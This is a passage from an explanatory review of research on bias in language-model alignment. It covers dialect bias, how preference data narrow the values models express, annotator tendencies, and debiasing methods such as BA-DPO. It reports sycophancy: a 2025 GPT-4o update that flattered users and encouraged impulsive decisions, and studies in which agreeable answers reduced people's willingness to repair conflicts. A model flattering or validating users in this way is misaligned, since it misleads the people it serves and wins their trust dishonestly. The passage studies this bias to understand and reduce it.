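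Part of that rise may come from the base model answering partly at random, as in Itzhak and colleagues' tests. The words "black" and "white" are also ambiguous. When the researchers replaced them with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the Instruct model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. When they stated that the words were colours, it did so 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the hint.

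Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model reads the words as colours, so whatever it learned about avoiding racism doesn't apply. Measurements of internal activations in the smaller 8B models support the claim that the words are read as colours. But if the model is pairing colours with moods, it's debatable whether the result is racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial.

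### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three gave SAE tweets higher marks for traits such as intelligence and politeness, and AAE tweets higher marks for rudeness and incoherence. When the models rated tweets one at a time, most differences were small to moderate. The difference in articulation was among the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

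Showing the two versions together generally increased the differences, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3, although some other Llama models didn't show the same increase. This matters for uses such as shortlisting job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

Labelling the tweets as AAE and SAE further increased the side-by-side bias in two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues' overt prompts named a race and contained no dialect, while the 2026 prompts kept the tweet and added a label. A model can describe Black people favourably in general and still rate a tweet lower when it is labelled as AAE.

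Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, probed ten open-weight models about prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAE than after SAE, a small effect (0.18 standard deviations). The direction was consistent, and for roommates it held in all ten models. But the averages combine base and instruction-tuned models, so they don't isolate the effect of alignment.

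Abdullah and Orji also replaced the dialect text with trivial differences, such as whether the person likes red or blue, and the scores still changed. The dialect scores were only modestly higher than that baseline. AAE also sometimes made opposite traits more likely, such as both "dirty" and "clean". In any study of this kind, a small change in one model's association score, such as the change after RLOO in Llama 3, may therefore be weak evidence about prejudice. Consistent differences between favourable and unfavourable traits across many models are better evidence.

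### Training aimed at the bias

None of the before-and-after comparisons used preference data designed to remove covert bias, as Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge of their own datasets. Annotators cannot reward equal treatment if no pair of answers differs in how it treats an AAE speaker. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about whether the bias can be removed. The preference data may even have encouraged the bias, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give lower scores to text in AAE.

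A proper test would write each request in both dialects and reward the model for answering both versions equally well. Bhatia and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for optimism, since DPO reversed stances on abortion when the preference pairs consistently favored one side.

Untargeted alignment may sometimes help as well. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models did. The comparison is mostly between different models rather than the same models before and after alignment, and completing a sentence about "us" is closer to an overt test of bias than a dialect probe is.

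Sun and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that bias can be removed. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on only 431 examples in which an ambiguous "black" or "white" received an answer about race. Stereotyped word associations fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, slightly below the unbiased 50%. When they changed only the model's earlier layers, its agreement with explicit stereotypes also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. When they changed the later layers, or all of them, the model failed to give a definite answer about 17% of the time. The method was supervised fine-tuning on a narrow problem involving two words.

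Dialect bias has proved harder to reduce. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English (AAE) the score it had originally given the Standard American English (SAE) version. When the model rated tweets separately, the difference between its scores for the two dialects shrank for traits such as laziness and incoherence but grew for others, including aggression and rudeness. The paper is inconsistent about which positive traits improved. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the differences grew for eight of the 12 traits.

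## Surveys: what people prefer and what models offer them

Preference data can lack the comparisons that would correct a bias in values, as they do for dialect bias, because annotators can choose only among the answers a model has written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about giving themselves time to heal.

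If the model offers four secular messages of consolation, an annotator who wanted a religious one picks the best of the four. The record looks the same as one from an annotator who wanted a secular message. A reward model fitted to such records learns which secular messages people like best, and collecting more of the same data doesn't show that some people wanted a religious one.

### What people chose and what models wrote

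Zhang and colleagues ran a survey and a model test on the same 60 prompts to find out how often models leave out answers that people want. The prompts were everyday requests for help with things like talking to one's mother or choosing electronics for a five-year-old niece. For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India).

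Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

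Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, with four answers to each. The researchers picked three of these by hand from answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote on request: one for each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the same model's ordinary answer. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, the balanced answer as 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer as 0. A person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices, excluding those of the ordinary answer.

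The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it on the same scale.

People's scores spread widely around the midpoint in all five countries, and the countries resembled one another, so most of the variation was within them. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people, counting as a match anyone who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

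For preference data, what a set of candidates contains matters more than any single answer. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, the set included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. If the chance were the same for every prompt, about 4% of single answers would be traditional and 9% survival-oriented. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not consistently widen the range of values.

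### How much do people disagree?

The 41% figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because each person's score is based on few choices. Americans picked the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other countries in between. Excluding those choices leaves about three answers per dimension for an American and four or five for an Indian, assuming the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts.

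If people had picked at random among the three remaining answers, with three choices per dimension, about 40% of them would have scored 0.5 or more on both dimensions. If the lowest model scores were near 0.5, as the paper's description suggests, random choice would have produced almost the same result. People probably weren't choosing at random, but we can't tell from the 41% how many had settled traditional values and how many had no strong preference.

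People chose the ordinary answer more often than the 25% expected from random choice among four options, which also suggests that models often offer people something they like. Zhang and colleagues left this answer out of the scores because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. When they included it, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country still scored on the survival side.

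The comparison is also mismatched because people chose from a menu that covered each dimension evenly, while the models wrote their answers from scratch. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that a finding that models agree too much depends on the baseline chosen. A closer baseline here would be answers that people wrote themselves. About 200 people in each country wrote such answers in an exploratory study, but the researchers used them to decide which dimensions to test.

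The figures of 15% and 30% come from the models alone, so these objections don't affect them. The figures do depend on the judge, which agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–84% of hand-picked answers for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension. But random mistakes would make traditional answers look too common. A judge that independently mislabelled one secular answer in five would label at least one answer traditional in 59% of sets that contained no traditional answers. Judge error could explain the low figures only if the judge systematically mislabelled traditional answers as secular.

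### Learning from the answers on offer

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether training on existing data could teach models the missing values. They used PRISM, which they consider the most diverse open preference dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes its 1,500 participants as English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples chosen to match the British and American censuses. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants from 75 countries wrote an opening prompt and rated answers from up to four models. The highest-rated model then wrote two answers at each later turn.

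The researchers kept PRISM's opening prompts but varied the candidate answers. One version used four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and another used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. In the last version, Llama generated the answers by negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely to be included.

Zhang and colleagues did this with a single instruction, which asked the model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" in one go. Each answer then depends on those already written, so the model can avoid repeating them. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all amounted to "Of course! What's on your mind?" With the instruction, one answer suggested spending five minutes on the neglected task, and another defended taking a break. The instruction named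 neither traditional nor survival-oriented values, but on the 60 survey prompts it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

For the training data, the GPT-4o judge replaced PRISM's participants and chose the answer in each set that best expressed a target value, as if every annotator wanted that value. The researchers then tried four ways of teaching two Llama chat models the value: showing them ten chosen answers in the prompt, SFT, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

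The table shows the share of comparisons in which the judge found the DPO-trained model closer to the target value than the original model. Each cell gives the result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama first, then for the 70-billion-parameter one. A result of 50% means no change.

| Target value | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
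|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the four methods could learn these values from ordinary candidates. "Barely" would be more accurate for PRISM's original answers, since all three training methods reached 60–65% on survival values. Negatively correlated answers did better in every comparison but one. (When the smaller Llama saw survival-oriented examples in its prompt, it scored 43% with negatively correlated answers and 49% with PRISM's.)

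The failures happen when the four candidates express a value equally. The choice among them is then arbitrary, so training pushes the model in different directions on different prompts. Secular-rational values were also hard to learn from ordinary candidates for this reason, even though the models already leaned that way. The training data had plenty of secular answers but few traditional ones to contrast them with.

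The penalty, β, also differed between some GRPO runs. Runs on ordinary candidates tended to collapse into refusals or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often set β at 0.4 for them and at 0.1 or 0.05 for runs on negatively correlated answers. The lower penalty could explain part of the gap. But for traditional values, β was the same for both kinds of answers from Llama, and the negatively correlated ones still led by 83% to 51% in the smaller model and 79% to 62% in the larger.

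Using one judge for both labelling and evaluation is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, but it doesn't show that people with those values would like the results. After seeing examples of secular-rational answers, the smaller Llama began a reply about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker. A judge can easily recognize a value stated in the answer, even if the advice hasn't changed. When the researchers later collected answers for people to compare, they told the model to leave out such openings.

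### The Community Alignment dataset

Those answers became Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each comparison is a choice among four answers from Llama 3.3 70B. All four come from negatively correlated sampling, except in the first turn of a conversation, where one is an ordinary answer. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

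The survey leaves open whether people's choices reflect settled values, and the dataset could help answer that. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can check how consistently one person chooses. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also measure how much people disagree. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

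The annotators are less representative than the survey's participants. They had to know some English and tended to be highly educated, and 69% of those in India were male. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

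The candidates also all come from a single aligned model, so a bias in what Llama 3.3 writes when asked for "diverse values" would affect every comparison. Candidates that vary in one respect may also be alike in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how agreeable the answers were in 3,144 of the English comparisons. In 68% of pairs, the chosen and rejected answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the chosen answer was more agreeable about as often as it was less so (16.5% and 15.7% of all pairs). This suggests that the data don't reward sycophancy, but most of these pairs can't be used to train a model to be less sycophantic either.

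### Pretraining or alignment?

Most of the 21 models in the survey had already been aligned, so their uniformity may come from alignment as much as from pretraining. If so, the candidate answers carry a bias from one round of alignment to the next, and the base model may contribute little to it. Testing the base versions of the same models would help settle this, but base models don't reliably answer requests.

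Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided that problem by having models play survey respondents. They gave 59 Pew Research Center questions on economics to three pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 families. Base models continued an interview transcript, while post-trained models followed an instruction to act as a participant. A language model then sorted the free-text replies into Pew's answer options.

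In all three pairs, the base model's answers were closer than the post-trained model's to the real distribution of opinion, both for the public as a whole and for each of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times more similar to one another, measured by shared word pairs, even at a high temperature. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

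But the post-trained models were generally better at estimating what percentage of people would give each answer. They evidently still had information about the range of opinion but didn't express it in their own answers. This fits the success of negatively correlated sampling, which draws out variety that a model's ordinary answers lack.

Other measurements also point to alignment. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, though the average difference was small. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama 3 8B gave 3.15 times as many distinct answers as the aligned version, but the aligned version's answers scored 5.95 times higher for quality. With this quality gap, a developer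 can't easily restore variety by taking candidate answers from the base model, because annotators would mostly be choosing between good and bad writing.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that alignment can cause uniformity. The researchers trained three models to favour one side of a cultural dimension, such as individualism over collectivism, and repeated this for both sides of six dimensions. With SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, which grew stronger as the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

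The models also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which of two answers matched the requested view. This would limit negatively correlated sampling, which relies on a model's ability to write from several points of view. If a developer draws each round's candidates from the latest policy, the missing views could become harder to obtain each round, entrenching the bias. The training was deliberately one-sided, though, and brief practice at recognizing viewpoints restored much of the lost ability with little change to the models' usual answers.

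All this evidence concerns how widely answers vary, but a base model can give varied answers that still lean one way on average. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. All five, including the oldest, leaned towards self-expression, so that leaning doesn't seem to depend on the heavier alignment of recent models. On the other dimension, GPT-3.5-turbo was markedly more secular, and the paper suggests that bias in human feedback may have contributed. These results come from survey questions, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers often don't match the values in its ordinary writing.

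### Does training use the wider choice?

Offering annotators more varied answers helps only if they choose the less familiar ones, even though they may prefer familiar text, and if training preserves the differences in their choices. Training often fails to preserve them. In the theory, a small β turns a modest majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model's answers, so a developer who pools everyone's choices can lose minority views that the dataset recorded.

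Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, found a similar loss even when they trained a separate model for each country. They turned answers from a large international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. Each copy moved closer to its country's profile in GLOBE, a separate study of managers' cultural values, and the average error fell by 16% to 28%. But the copies stayed close to one another and kept only about 18% of the variation between the real profiles, compared with 30% after SFT on the same data.

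For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also trained on Community Alignment, which brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. They criticize the dataset for covering only five countries and for recording preferences among general assistant answers instead of isolating the values behind them. The Brazilian result is less surprising given Zhang and colleagues' survey, in which countries barely differed on everyday prompts. Choices on such prompts may reflect differences among individual Brazilians much more than differences between Brazil and France.

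Existing preference data can teach a model some values if developers select pairs whose answers differ on them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) pooled Community Alignment with five other preference datasets and searched for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a given value better than the other. DPO on 4,000 such pairs consistently moved models towards the chosen value. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs on contested topics in common datasets don't differ in values, so developers need to set those pairs aside first.

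Selection has limits too. Liu and colleagues started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but the six datasets together didn't contain enough usable pairs for 17 of them. The shortage was somewhat worse because they required a separate set of pairs for each value. Developers would have to collect new candidates for those 17 values.

Dierking and colleagues suggest changing the training objective as well. For questions with several legitimate perspectives, a developer would choose how often each should appear, and training would maximize reward while staying close to those proportions. Within each perspective, the best policy favours the same answers as ordinary RLHF, so only the balance between perspectives changes. In their experiments, this improved the reward on one dimension while moving the model's stances on another closer to the chosen proportions. The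 method relies on a language model to recognize the perspective in each answer, and it doesn't determine what the proportions should be.

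## Annotator studies: how people judge model-written answers

Even when the candidate answers differ, annotators may not choose the one that would correct the model. Typicality bias, a preference for text to which a model assigns a high probability, would lead them to choose answers that match the model's existing biases instead. Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in existing datasets.

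### A preference for predictable text

Their main test used HelpSteer, in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Correct answers might also be more predictable, so the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. For each answer they calculated $\bar\ell$, the average log-probability of its tokens under a base model, and then fitted this equation:

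$$P(A\text{ rated more helpful than }B)=\sigma\big(\alpha(\bar\ell_A-\bar\ell_B)\big)$$

α would be zero if predictability made no difference. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness in the regression, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

In the matched pairs, a difference of one standard deviation was about 0.62, so the tokens of the more predictable answer were nearly twice as probable on average. Multiplying 0.62 by 0.57 gives log-odds of 0.35, so raters would find the more predictable answer more helpful about 59% of the time. In further checks on four datasets with five base models, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. Those checks didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 labeled one of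 the datasets.

An α of this size is probably too small to make annotators favour a stereotype. For example, a model that makes a nurse a woman 80% of the time might write two 300-token stories that differ only in the nurse's sex. The log-odds are 1.39, or less than 0.005 per token. With α at 0.57, annotators would choose the story about a woman 50.07% of the time. Training on those choices would raise the policy's share of female nurses from 80% to 80.4% with β at 0.1, or to 84% with β at 0.01. But people may react much more strongly to a stereotype than to an average over every word, and the regression can't measure that.

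Part of α may also reflect quality that a correctness rating misses. A rambling answer can be factually correct, hard to predict and unhelpful. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make pairs of short stories that differed only in predictability. They scored eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence and fit to the prompt, compared with one of the more predictable ones. A reader who picks the predictable story from such a pair may be picking it because it is better. Length could contribute to α too, since annotators tend to favour long answers and later words are usually easier to predict than opening ones.

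### Do trained models pick up the preference?

In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes a model favour predictable text when it acts as a judge. If it did, AI labelling would carry that bias into the next model's preference data. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. Every version wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

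The models' writing became more predictable with training. OLMo-2's trained versions wrote stories that were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than its base version's, and Zephyr's wrote stories that were 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured by the other family's base model. Nearly all of this drop came with SFT, before the models were trained on any preference pairs. The stories became still more predictable after DPO when measured by each family's own final model, but annotators' taste isn't needed to explain the drop measured by the other family's base model.

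Training barely changed how the models judged stories. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained version favoured the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than its base version did. This estimate rests on only ten writing prompts, so the true increase could be almost 3 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already favoured predictable stories by about 2.5 points on an average pair, while Zephyr's showed no clear preference.

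This doesn't contradict the HelpSteer result, because the judges were language models comparing stories and the HelpSteer raters were people. It suggests that a model can learn to write more predictably without learning to reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't test reward models, which learn from annotators' choices more directly.

Training had larger effects on other preferences. When asked which story was more creative, trained judges favoured longer stories more strongly than their base versions did. Given the same question, Zephyr's SFT version chose a story with its words scrambled over the intact story 87% of the time, but it chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was better. For a developer who uses a small model to label preference data, the wording of the question may matter more than any preference for predictable text.

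### A preference for agreement

Annotators can also add a bias by rewarding answers that agree with the user. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but with everything else equal, no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

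The regression predicted 71% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The features, including agreement, therefore seem to capture most of what a reward model could learn from these choices.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception and two replies. One reply agreed with the user, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

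The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so the experiment shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool annotators. It doesn't show that they like to hear their own views confirmed. The HH-RLHF analysis comes closer to showing this, because its annotators were judging replies to their own messages. Annotators in both studies also rewarded truth, which fits the later finding by Shapira and colleagues that reward models favour agreement on only a minority of prompts.

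According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that when people asked AI about their own lives, sycophantic answers made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. If ordinary users reward such answers, training on their ratings is risky.

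### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

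OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This case shows feedback creating a bias rather than a model inheriting one from its base model. OpenAI describes its updates as new post-training, and the earlier version it restored was more balanced. OpenAI is more cautious about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of these changes. If the main reward had been holding sycophancy in check, the model must also have had some tendency to flatter before the ratings were added, and that tendency could have come from any earlier stage.

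OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of its launch tests covered sycophancy and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions when it decided to release the model. Users' preferences had also helped to shape the reward.

### Who the annotators are and how they work

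Annotators' backgrounds also affect their judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes earlier research on this. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which text they labelled as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. These studies mostly concern labels such as toxicity, and their findings may not carry over to choices between two assistant answers. But if a model already reflects the views of one group, annotators from that group seem less likely to notice or correct its leanings.

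The paper is mainly about a more temporary influence, the annotator's state while working. In its version of the Bradley–Terry model, the reward a person assigns to an answer depends on that state, and the reward model learns from an average over all the states in the data. Suppose rested annotators prefer a measured reply to an effusively reassuring one 60% of the time, and exhausted annotators prefer it 40% of the time. If exhausted annotators do 80% of the labelling, the measured reply will be chosen in only 44% of comparisons.

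Strain could also carry over from other work, since a vendor may move the same people between reviewing harmful content and ranking answers. But most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from preference ranking. Preference datasets available for research usually don't record workload, breaks or what an annotator had just been reading. The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and an audit plan, but no measurements.

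### Choices without a settled preference

Some recorded choices may not reflect any stable preference, whatever state the annotator was in. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on six decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

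In other cases, people construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. They may then choose differently if the wording or order changes. People can also each answer consistently but interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question would expose many non-attitudes but not these differences in interpretation.

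Ghafouri and colleagues tested annotators' consistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any annotators will reverse some close votes, but the study also found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so a larger sample wouldn't cancel it out.

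The problem is probably smaller when one answer is clearly better than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such comparisons reflect stable preferences, and focus their criticism on judgements about harm, neutrality and other contested values. Correcting a model's social or political leanings would depend on these same contested judgements.

Annotators who choose at random weaken the correction that preference data can make to a model's leaning. Suppose 30% of annotators have no preference and choose at random, while 70% of the others choose the answer that counters the leaning. The recorded preference for that answer falls from 70% to 64%, and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.58. Preferences that people form as they read could do more harm, because the model supplies the text. For example, an annotator with no prior view on assisted dying may adopt a framing that all the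 candidate answers share.

### Judgement after working with a biased AI

Annotators on a long project may read thousands of answers from one model, and their judgement could drift towards the model's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found this kind of drift in a much simpler task. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

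A new group then did the same task with the network. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network. While they worked with it, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers averaged 56%, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for that trial, so they had learned its bias and were not just deferring to it. When the other answers came from people instead of the network, the participants' bias did not grow.

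The network had exaggerated the original bias because its training labels were noisy. Glickman and Sharot retrained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", and its answers had the same 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. Preference data are noisy too, but a reward model learns graded scores, so it might not go to the same extreme.

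Glickman and Sharot did not test preference annotators, and none of the annotator studies above measured such a drift. Their task differed from annotation in two ways that could matter. Participants saw the AI's verdict on every item, whereas annotators typically see only the candidate answers, and the judgments about faces had a measurable right answer. A direct test would give annotators the same comparisons before and after several weeks of reading one model's answers, with a control group reading answers from many models. Repeating the comparisons would also help identify the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

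### Estimating the bias that annotators share

If annotators' choices combine quality with a known bias, a developer can try to model the two separately. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. The developer first declares an attribute that shouldn't affect the choice, such as length. The probability that annotator $k$ prefers answer A is then

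$$P_k(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\theta_k(\delta_A-\delta_B)\big)$$

Here δ is 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is how strongly annotator $k$ favours the attribute. As in ordinary DPO, the rewards come from the policy. Training adjusts the policy and the bias terms together.

The extra term changes how much the policy learns from each choice. Suppose θ is 1, only one answer in the pair has the attribute, and the policy is still identical to the reference policy. DPO gives every such comparison a weight of 0.5. BA-DPO gives it a weight of 0.27 if the annotator chose the answer with the attribute, because the bias already explains much of that choice. If the annotator chose the other answer, the weight is 0.73.

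Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators' choices reveal how biased they are relative to one another, but not how biased they are as a group. If everyone favours long answers by one point, the data look exactly as they would if long answers deserved an extra point and nobody was biased. The developer therefore has to decide how often the finished model should show the favoured attribute. By default, BA-DPO's target is the reference policy's rate.

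The researchers first tested the method on biases they had planted. They ended each answer in UltraFeedback with a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated annotators then chose between the answers, with an average bias of about one point towards women's names and another towards Black-coded names. The table shows how often each model signed with such names, using the version of BA-DPO that has one bias term per attribute for all annotators:

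| Model | Names | Reference policy | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Women's | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Black-coded | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Women's | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black-coded | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, with no loss in quality as scored by a separate reward model. Giving each annotator a separate bias term barely changed the policy, because the policy doesn't receive the annotator's identity as input. The test favoured the method, since the simulated annotators chose according to the same equation that the method assumes.

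The test with real people used MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators, four per comparison. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers by 96 tokens in the smaller model and 68 in the larger one, and BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of that increase.

Removing only half isn't necessarily a failure, because some longer answers are better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also checked whether each policy's implicit reward predicted annotators' choices more accurately when the two answers differed in length. After DPO, the smaller model was 13 percentage points more accurate on such pairs than on others. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 0–2 points, and it reduced the larger model's gap from 9 points to 3–5. R-DPO, an older correction for length, removed 77% to 89% of the added tokens but overcorrected,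 so its implicit reward favoured shorter answers.

BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that a developer declares. In the signature experiment, declaring one of the two attributes did not remove the bias on the other. The results from real annotators cover only length and formatting, so the method is still untested on their social biases. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public dataset that both identifies its annotators and marks answers by gender or race.

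The default setting also preserves any bias in the reference policy. If the reference policy makes the nurse a woman in 80 stories out of 100, and biased annotators would push that to 92, BA-DPO should bring the figure back towards 80. To reach an even split, the developer would have to set the target to 50.

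## Audits of released reward models

Someone has to find a bias before a developer can declare it for BA-DPO to correct. Researchers often find biases by auditing reward models that others have released. They use the models to score answers that differ in one feature, compare the scores with people's judgements, and sometimes search the training data for an explanation. These audits take little compute because they need little or no training. But a bias in a released reward model's scores could come from its starting model, the candidate responses, the annotators' choices or the training method.

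### Changing one feature at a time

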